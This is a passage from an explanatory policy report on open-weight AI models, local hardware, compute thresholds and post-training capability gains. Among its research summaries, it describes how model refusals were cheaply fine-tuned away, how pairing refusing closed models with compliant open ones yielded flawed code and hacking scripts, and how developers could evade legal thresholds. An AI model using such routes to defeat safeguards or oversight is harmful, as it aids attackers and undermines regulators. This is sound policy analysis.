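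The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the model's gains since K3, probably because most of the ability comes from programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better in biology, where a model that has never read certain facts can't easily work them out from harmless ones. The test may also be too easy to show the full effect, since the unfiltered model already scored close to the maximum. Anyone with the weights can now try to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning on security data, and the comparison doesn't measure how much fine-tuning that would take.

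Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It's unusual for a developer to commit to such a principle and publish numbers alongside it, and other companies should be asked for the same. But the principle is limited as a safety rule because the closed models in the comparison come with monitoring and account bans, so three months of public access to them doesn't show what happens when everyone has the same ability without those controls. The rule also permits more hacking ability whenever a closed company releases a stronger model.

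Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's restraint therefore did little to limit the capability available to the public, because another company's open model already scored higher.

### Known cases of misuse

The public record of crimes committed with open-weight models is fairly limited, partly because nobody keeps logs of how a private copy is used. Companies that run closed models can search their records for abuse and publish what they find. With open models, investigators have to rely on captured software or on what criminals advertise.

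One early case is WormGPT, a chatbot offered for sale on criminal forums in 2023. The security company SlashNext tested it and got a persuasive fraudulent email asking an employee to pay an invoice. SlashNext reported that the service used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had published two years earlier. Training GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of the European threshold, so only a very strict compute rule would have covered it.

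In 2025 another security company, Cato Networks, examined two newer services sold under the same name. One ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and the other sent its requests to xAI's closed model Grok. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't prevent misuse, but xAI can cut off such a customer when it finds one, while Mistral has no comparable way to stop the service running on Mixtral.

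### The dispute over restricting releases

Open weights have uses that a hosted service can't match. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and the developer can't change or withdraw a model it depends on. AISI makes both points about open models in general, and adds that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights. Open models also put pressure on prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time.

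Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. More organisations can use them to check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. The argument is strong for security teams that can't send their code to an outside company, but weaker for organisations that have nobody to install the fixes, which are often the easiest targets.

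Much of the disagreement is about what to compare an open model with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the additional harm an open model enables compared with closed models and ordinary tools such as web search. They found that most studies of misuse hadn't measured this. That year the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open models and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

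The marginal-risk test is sensible, but applying it to one release at a time can miss a large change over a year, because each new open model may add only a little to the one before it. The evidence has also changed since 2024, when no open model could complete an attack like the one K3 finished. Lambert, who writes about open models, had thought that an open-weight version of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model would have been fine. By October 2026, he was asking whether he had been wrong about the risks.

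Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that if nobody can restrict offensive hacking ability to well-meaning people any longer, debating access to one closed model is beside the point, and organisations should prepare for attacks. This seems right for abilities that open models already have, but it doesn't mean the next release will be harmless, particularly in biology, where defence is harder.

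### Release in stages

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of release options, from fully closed models through hosted access, an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), and downloadable weights to full openness. A developer can move along this range gradually and stop if something goes wrong.

Some open-weight developers already offer a new model through their own service for a few weeks before releasing the weights, so that they face no competition from other hosts during that time. This period was about two weeks for K3.1 Pro. K3 became available on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July, and AISI and CAISI published their first assessment on 23 July. Outsiders can therefore test a model while the developer can still withhold the weights, although a week or so is only long enough for some tests. A law could lengthen the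 period and let a regulator delay the release of the weights if the results were bad.

Limiting access to the weights to approved researchers fails as soon as one of them shares the files. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can do some of the same work on the developer's machines, where they can study the model's internals without taking a copy.

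### Could a government enforce a ban?

A ban on future releases is feasible in one respect, because few companies can train a model near the frontier and a government can find their clusters. To enforce a ban on weights that are already public, a government would have to search private computers. Removing the weights from the main download sites would mostly inconvenience law-abiding users.

The harder problem is that the leading open models come from China. On Raschka's December figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If the United States had forbidden its companies to publish weights, the best open model would still have been Kimi, and American users who wanted an open model would have had to use a Chinese one. If only China had forbidden publication, the best open model would have been up to three months further behind the frontier,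 assuming no other country had a better one than Ergo. Washington also has little direct influence over Moonshot, Kimi's developer. In July the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that chip controls had not kept it from building K3.

China may have its own reasons to act. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict the export of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. The measures are a draft open for public comment, according to AsiaOne. Publishing weights makes them available abroad, so the rules could affect open models. That would depend on whether the final version counts a general-purpose model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities as a restricted tool.

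## What can people run on hardware they already own?

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but hardly anyone owns a computer with enough memory to run it. Smaller open models run on a gaming PC or a good laptop, where neither hosting companies nor any feasible compute rule can control their use. How much this matters depends on how good the smaller models are and how much computing a harmful project takes.

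### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. The rule is:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight needs about 16 GB of memory. That fits on a gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 in 2025. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1.4 TB at the same precision, so it requires a server.

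Developers more often train with 16 bits per weight, which would make the 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB. Storing the weights with fewer bits is called quantization. Software typically divides the weights into small groups, saves a scaling factor for each group, and rounds each weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can express. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually not by much at 4 bits but by more below that. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot reduced the loss of accuracy in K3 by using 4-bit weights during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with rounded weights.

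The rule gives the minimum memory a model needs. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.8 27B should take 13.5 GB at 4 bits, but the version most people download is 17 GB because it keeps some weights at higher precision. A model also needs working memory for the conversation so far. Epoch AI calculates that on the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 14.6 GB for weights, 7.1 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for other software, which just fits on the card. The RTX 5090 can hold a model of at most about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which on the same assumptions would lower that limit to about 25 billion, though newer designs need less memory per token.

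### Why the largest open models are sparse

In a sparse model, also called a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 for each token, so each token uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, a token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, compared with 5.6 × 10^12 if every parameter were active. But the next token may need different experts, so the machine still needs enough memory to hold all of them, which makes sparse models better suited to a data centre than to a gaming card.

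A sparse model uses only some of its weights for each token, which makes it faster because a chip has to read every active weight from memory to produce a token. The investor Tunguz gave two local models 25 tasks from venture capital work. A dense model, which uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token, produced 52 tokens a second, and a sparse one with 35 billion produced 113. Their quality scores were almost the same, but the sparse model took longer per task because it wrote three times as much.

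### Owning and renting

K3 runs on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips. According to *Kimi K3*, from the chip rental company Vast.ai, developers can rent such a machine and pay only for the time they use. Anyone with a credit card can therefore run K3, though most people would have to go through a rental company, which knows who is paying and can cut them off. But eight chips perform far fewer than the 10^20 operations per second at which President Biden's order would have required a report, and a rule strict enough to cover them would apply to many ordinary customers.

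Home computers are also becoming able to run models that once needed a server, because software can keep most of a model outside the graphics card. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on one RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary system memory. By the rule above, the weights need at least 374 GB, which is far more than a normal PC has, but a determined buyer could get that much. The same model solved nearly as many of BB Arena's web hacking tasks as Claude Opus 5 did.

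*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an even more extreme case, a 1.5 TB model running slowly on a machine with 25 GB of memory. Most of the model has to stay on the drive. For K3 at 4 bits, each token would need about 52 GB of weights, and a fast consumer drive reads perhaps 10 GB a second. A thousand-token answer would take almost an hour and a half, and a hacking attempt that needed 100,000 tokens would take about six days. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up somewhat. For now this is a poor way to carry out an attack, but it might be good enough for someone who wants answers to a few dangerous questions.

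### How far home models trail the frontier

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The models that fit on one card were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months behind on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The index includes both of those tests, so the first three figures are not fully independent.

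Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LMArena fits that explanation, as does a similar pattern among open models of all sizes. *How far behind are open models?* finds that they trail closed models by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

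Epoch AI has not updated its gaming-card figure, but there are rough estimates for 2026. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) relays a forum user's comparison on Epoch AI's general index, in which Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 153. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 152 almost nine months earlier. This estimate of the lag is imprecise because the 90% intervals for individual models are often 3 to 5 points wide, equivalent to about three or four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

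The Artificial Analysis index suggests a shorter lag. Qwen 3.8 27B scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level by early March, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), so Qwen was at least five months behind. Both estimates fit Epoch AI's old range, allowing for some error. Open models of any size trail by about four months on Epoch AI's index, so having to fit on a gaming card seems to add only a few months.

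It would be surprising if a model with 27 billion parameters were really almost as useful as one with 753 billion. Some users on the same forum said that Qwen gets stuck in loops of second thoughts, and that open models are far behind the frontier in specialised engineering such as radio and signal processing. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, was more impressed. On a laptop and a small desktop machine, the model built a working image-labelling tool and answered questions about a large codebase by searching its files.

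But it generated only 15 to 30 tokens a second. At its highest reasoning setting, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took about two minutes, but the drawing was worse. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports an average of 29 minutes per index task on a hosted service generating 64 tokens a second. At Willison's speeds, the same task would take one to two hours. A home model can match last year's frontier models on a test and still complete much less work in a day.

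Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year. That seems a reasonable assumption for general skills such as writing and everyday programming, but a less safe one for rare skills that benchmarks hardly test. Compute rules still have some indirect influence on small models, because these improve so fast partly through distillation from larger ones, as Epoch AI notes. A rule aimed at small models directly would have to be much stricter than today's. Using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to estimate training compute, Alibaba would have had to train Qwen 3.8 27B on more than 60 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, about four times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

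### Four campaigns on old chips

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) tries to estimate how much computing power a harmful campaign needs. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, argues that rules for large models leave a serious gap by not covering smaller ones.

The first part of the study covers more than 5,000 open language models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. For a given average score and date, Puri took all the models that had passed that score by then and found the size that a quarter of them were at or below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The leaderboard closed in February 2025, so that year is roughly 2024. The best model scored only 52%, so the trend describes fairly modest abilities. It may also reflect what people chose to upload, since one good small model can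 lead to hundreds of slightly altered copies.

For the second part, Puri chose four real cases and asked what it would take to produce the same material with models under 30 billion parameters:

- **Disinformation:** some 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum.
- **Phishing:** criminals impersonated staff of the network equipment company Ubiquiti in 2015 and obtained over $46 million. The simulation has about ten emails going to each of 1,000 employees.
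- **Voice cloning:** a fraudster's software holds a live phone call in a stolen voice, so it has to transcribe the victim's words, compose a reply and speak it within a second or two.
- **Deepfakes:** DeepNude, an app from 2019, turned photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The simulation produces about 100,000 images.

Puri measured how much computation a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from 2017, did for each piece of text, image or speech. Multiplying this by the number of pieces and dividing by the length of the campaign gave the speed the hardware would need. Since nobody knows the exact figures, Puri ran many simulations with values drawn at random from ranges, such as 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each. Puri then raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for uncounted work, such as researching the victims.

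A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which a buyer could get second-hand for a few thousand dollars, exceeded the upper estimates for all four campaigns. Neither chip was under export control.

A simple check supports this for the two text campaigns. The largest version of the Brexit campaign comes to 10 million tokens, which Willison's machines could generate in four to eight days with reasoning off. At the same speed, the largest phishing campaign, at 12.5 million tokens, would take five to ten days. Both original campaigns took about two weeks.

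### What the simulation leaves out

Puri assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for these jobs, but acknowledges that this isn't fully proven. The assumption has some support from an experiment Puri cites, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive on politics as many larger ones. Small models have also improved a lot since the ones Puri profiled, so the assumption looks safer now.

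A bigger limitation is that writing the text may never have been the hard part. The phishing simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts. A botnet needs thousands of accounts that the platform hasn't closed, and a fraudster needs somewhere to send the money. The Brexit and Ubiquiti campaigns also took place before modern language models existed. Puri's result therefore shows that the need for computing power wouldn't stop someone from repeating them with AI, but not how much more harm AI would let them do. Measuring that added harm for deepfakes and cloned voices requires evidence from actual victims.

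### Why not lower the limits?

Puri compared the harmful campaigns with five ordinary, lawful uses of AI and concluded that each use needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a government limit on compute low enough to stop the campaigns would stop those uses as well.

Puri's own numbers don't quite support that. The table gives Puri's estimates for the lawful jobs, but the figures for the two campaigns come from multiplying out Puri's ranges at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, without the extra tenfold margins.

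| Job | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| A day of transcription in a 20-person call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| A day of email screening for 1,000 staff | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Phishing campaign | 10^15 to 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Object recognition for four hours of self-driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 10^17 to 10^18 |
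| Training a system that recommends adverts | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Only the training job clearly needs more compute than both text campaigns. Call-centre transcription needs less than either. Puri's estimate for email screening is also lower than both, but it seems to contain an error. Puri counts 800,000 tokens, while 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million. The corrected total is about 10^16 FLOP, the same as the smallest disinformation campaign.

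The argument still holds after the correction, because it only requires that some lawful jobs use as much compute as harmful ones. To stop a disinformation campaign of 6 × 10^17 FLOP, a government would have to limit each user to less than two hours on one A100 running at 30% of its peak speed. Almost any laboratory or company that uses AI would exceed that, and a campaign organiser could divide the work among several machines.

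This argument counts against restricting who may use chips, but much less against training compute thresholds. A lower training threshold would put duties on more developers without stopping a hospital or call centre from running the finished model. But even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP would miss some of the models in Puri's simulation. For example, Microsoft trained the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

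Puri accepts that compute limits can still help where harm grows with the amount of computing, as with mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones. For other threats, the amount of computing is a poor guide to the damage. An influence campaign, for example, may need only a few tens of thousands of posts.

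## How much capability can be added after training?

The campaigns in Puri's simulation used unmodified small models. But users can improve a model after its developer has finished with it, by letting it work longer on each problem, connecting it to other software or giving it data that the developer never had. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements non-model gains because they don't come from a better base model.

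The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three kinds of capability gain after training. Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and other software around the model, or from fine-tuning it for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from something restricted, such as classified data. Apart from fine-tuning, none of this adds to the compute used in training, so a threshold based on that compute doesn't count it.

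### More attempts at each problem

The simplest way to get better answers from extra inference is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate method on an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

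The model first writes 16 separate solutions to a problem. Software draws four of them at random and prompts the model with the problem and those four to write an improved solution. Sixteen such draws produce a new set of 16 solutions, and the process repeats with that set. After ten rounds, the software picks one of the final solutions at random. Nothing outside the model checks which solutions are correct, but the method can still work because even a wrong solution may contain correct steps that the model can reuse.

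On 30 problems from a 2025 maths competition, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.2%, about level with OpenAI's much larger o3-mini at its high setting. A majority vote over the same number of answers scored 68.3%, so most of the gain came from repetition alone. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, where more thinking can't supply facts the model never learned, the method raised accuracy only from 41.9% to 47.4%, slightly less than voting did.

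In the maths tests, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed fairly stable from round to round, while its accuracy rose towards that share. So the method mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do sometimes, which is most useful to people who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

It also takes very little hardware. Suppose each solution is 8,000 tokens long. Counting the old solutions that the model has to reread, one problem takes roughly 6 million tokens, or about 5 × 10^16 FLOP. One A100 running at 30% of its peak speed would finish in less than ten minutes.

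### Tools around the model

Google's Big Sleep combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, a program for running software step by step and inspecting it when it fails. The model reads part of the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and writes an input meant to trigger it. The system runs the program on that input and returns the result to the model, which revises its guess. Engineers call the software around a model a scaffold. According to Goemans and colleagues, Big Sleep was the first language model agent to find a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. They give no result for the same model without the tools, so the case doesn't show how much the tools helped.

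Building a good scaffold takes skill and many test runs, but anyone can copy it once the design is public. A developer also can't try every scaffold before releasing a model. In autumn 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and used it for espionage.

### Restricted data and equipment

A government could combine a model with undisclosed software vulnerabilities, data on enhanced pathogens or a realistic practice network for cyberattacks. Because these assets are secret, outsiders can hardly measure what they add. Goemans and colleagues suggest the gain could be large, citing research in which specialised datasets helped as much as using a thousand times more pre-training compute would.

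That research is *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), and it didn't involve secret data. In one of its examples, Google fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned maths and science text. This was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 67-fold on maths tests and about fivefold on broader science tests. The maths figure passed 2,000 only when the model also generated 64 or more answers and chose the most common one, which is an inference gain. The only larger figure, over 3,900, is for teaching a model to follow instructions. Asset gain may still be important, but the thousandfold figure is weak evidence for it.

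### Converting gains into training compute

Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit for improvements that researchers had measured on different tests. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the improvement added. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Meta's Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of maths and factual knowledge. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

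Most techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The increase in inference costs ranged from none to a hundredfold or more. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test also doesn't carry over to others. Giving a model a calculator, for example, doesn't improve its knowledge of history, whereas more pre-training improves most abilities.

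Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 10× as much pre-training compute to match the reasoning model o1 on three maths and science tests. Part of o1's gain came from further training, which regulators can count. But that training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. If both estimates are right, a regulator who counted all the training compute would record an increase of less than 10%, even though the model improved as much as it would have with about ten times the pre-training compute.

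### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine how a developer could sell a capable model without crossing a legal threshold:

- **Fine-tuning:** the developer trains a model to just below the threshold, then continues on general data and calls this fine-tuning.
- **Reuse:** the developer builds a new model from an older one, for example by distillation, so that it needs less training of its own. The older model could be above the threshold if the developer never releases it.
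- **Expansion:** the developer copies the weights of a small trained model into a larger one and trains the larger one from there.
- **Extra inference:** the developer trains a smaller model and lets it think longer about each request.

Much of the paper concerns President Biden's order, which no longer applies, but the European rules have since become more detailed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what a developer must include when checking a model against the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table lists these requirements alongside Pistillo and Villalobos' estimates of how much training compute each method saves.

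| Method | Saving in training compute | What the Commission counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Little for general ability | All of it |
| Reuse | Up to about 10× | Training of the new model and generation of non-public data for it, but not training of the older model |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | Training of both the small and the large model |
| Extra inference | About 100×, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Nothing |

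A developer can't escape the EU AI Act's compute threshold by splitting one training run into several, but distillation remains a gap. A company could train a very large model, keep it private, and sell a smaller one distilled from it. The private model may come under the Act if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product, but it's arguable whether distilling a product counts as such a process.

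According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models. This power could close any of the gaps if someone notices the model and tests it properly.

### The one-third rule

Different rules apply to someone who modifies another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that already counts as a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The original developer has no such allowance. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, everything the developer later does to a model counts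 as part of the same model, so the compute keeps adding up.

Even a modifier who passes the limit has fairly light duties in most cases, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. The full duties for systemic risk apply only if the original model was classed as a systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission expects few modifications for now to use a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 2 70B, that limit would be about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Removing the model's refusals cost $200, which buys about 3 × 10^20 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's rate for chip time, or roughly a thousandth of the limit.

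Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the limit from a third to 15%. They use a published relation between training compute and prediction error, in which 14.4% more compute reduces the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from chance. This limit is better grounded than a third, for which the guidelines give no calculation. However, it would still be hundreds of times too high for the Llama case. Both limits test whether someone has trained a model enough to change its general abilities, but removing its safeguards takes almost no training. A limit low enough to cover such cases would impose duties on a huge number of hobbyists and small companies.

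### Does extra inference break training thresholds?

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP. Its training compute would be well below the European threshold, even though it performed like a model above California's higher one.

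Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold wouldn't easily solve this. A threshold applies to models, but the amount of inference depends on how someone uses the model and can differ from one question to the next.

Ord wrote when reports suggested that pre-training had stopped delivering large improvements. Events fitted this picture for a while. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had put its effort into post-training a smaller model. But progress in pre-training has since sped up again, judging by OpenAI's record of prediction error. The most capable models still take a great deal of training compute, so a threshold can cover them, and Ord's argument applies better to models below the threshold.

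For those models, the rule of thumb is too generous on many tasks. By that rule, the 160 or so answers in Venkatraman and colleagues' method are worth about a 35-fold increase in training compute, whatever the subject. That may be reasonable for competition maths, but not for the knowledge test, where accuracy rose by less than six points. Ord acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau that no amount of inference can overcome. Pistillo and Villalobos find that returns usually level off once extra inference has replaced about a hundredfold increase in training compute, though they continue for longer in maths and coding. Unfortunately, hacking is largely a coding task, and an attacker can check an answer by running it.

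Weak models also make poor use of extra inference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security company Irregular that gave agents much larger token budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took 50 million. Older models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done and planned badly, according to a summary of the study, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*. Models released after November 2025 kept improving with more tokens.

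This supports the objection that the base model still limits what inference and scaffolds can achieve. Goemans and colleagues consider this objection and reply that the capabilities available to everyone keep rising, even if the best ones remain at the frontier. Their reply seems right to me, because open models are only months behind and will probably acquire the same ability to use large budgets. The AISI result also implies that when a threshold triggers testing, a developer who tests with a small budget can miss attacks that a patient user would find.

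Heavy inference on a single problem doesn't need a cluster large enough for a government to see, though doing it at scale might. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained efficiently with 10^24 FLOP uses around 10^11 FLOP per token at inference. A thousand-token answer therefore takes 10^14 FLOP. Ord's ten-thousandfold increase raises that to 10^18, or about three hours on one A100 at 30% of its peak speed. Answering a million such questions a day would take more than 100,000 of these chips, which would be much harder to hide, but Ord notes that a company could spread this work over many sites more easily than it could spread a training run.

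Controls on hardware can therefore limit how many people use a model in this way, or how many targets one attacker can work on at once, but they cannot prevent a few determined attempts. In the AISI tests, a 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether even a large search for software vulnerabilities would stand out from the workloads of a cloud company's ordinary customers.

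## Can systems built from weak or safe models be dangerous?

Compute thresholds apply to one model at a time, but people also use models together. One person can divide a job among models from different companies, a developer can build a team of agents (models that use tools to work through many steps), and agents run by different people can influence each other. Goemans and colleagues warn that widespread use can produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict from the individual models.

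Adding up the training compute of every model in a team wouldn't help much. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Five such models would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP together, roughly a third of the European threshold.

### One user, several models

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired closed models that refuse harmful requests with weaker open models that mostly comply. They tested whether each pair could write deliberately insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts, and make explicit images. The table gives some of the success rates. No closed model in the table succeeded more than 2% of the time on its own.

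| Task | Open model | Closed model | Open model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 43% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 50% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 22% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 30% |

For flawed code, the largest increase was from 3% to 43%. Mistral 7B alone did much better than Llama alone, so adding Claude only doubled Mistral's success rate. The rates are rough, since GPT-4 graded the code and also simulated the readers of the manipulative posts. But the gaps are large, and success generally rose when either model in the pair was stronger.

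*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a closed model adds much only when the task is too hard for the open one. Open models have become so capable that combining the two matters less for many crimes than it did in 2024. Someone who can run Kimi K3 may not need a second model. Combinations are still a problem for abilities that only the newest closed models have. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that people can still use strongly safeguarded closed models to bring out dangerous capabilities in open ones.

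In many such pairs of open and closed models, the closed model would be above a compute threshold, so its developer would have tested it, and it might well have passed. Jones and colleagues want developers to test their models in combination with others and to repeat the tests throughout a model's life, because a new open model can make an old closed one more dangerous even if nobody has changed it.

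### General intelligence from a network of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task humans routinely do, could first appear as a network of agents, none of them general by itself. They call this "patchwork AGI". Most safety work assumes that AGI will first appear as a single model.

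The argument starts from the uneven skills of current models, which may solve a very hard problem and then fail an easy one. A frontier model is also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use many cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards let these agents find each other and pass on work they can't do. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might collect company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. A better coordinator could make the whole network much more capable very quickly without a large training run, so a compute threshold would give no warning.

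People might not notice straight away that such a network had become generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks in many fields that no single member can solve.

The paper describes future networks and offers little direct evidence that they will become general. There is some evidence that models have complementary skills. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models at writing rules that detect cyberattacks. Six models led or tied for the lead in at least one of the five stages, and only one model led in two. But the study leaves combining the models to future work, so we don't know whether a combination would work better than a single model.

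The premise about uneven skills has also weakened. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The best closed models now usually complete AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. If single models keep improving this fast, one may become general before any network does. The argument about cost would still hold, since a cheap specialist can be good enough for a job even if a frontier model would do it better.

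### Small teams against one large model

Several tests in 2026 compared teams of small models with single larger ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model with helpers for web search, coding and reading files. The small model with helpers matched a 32-billion-parameter model with the same tools on general assistant tasks (23% each) and beat it on competition maths, 55% to 45%. It did slightly worse on the other three tests.

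The planner mattered far more than the helpers, so a dangerous team may need only one good planner. Once the planner could reason at length, helpers with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as helpers with 32 billion. *SwarmBench* (2026) similarly found that weak planners often cost more and achieved less, because they needed more exchanges and repeated work.

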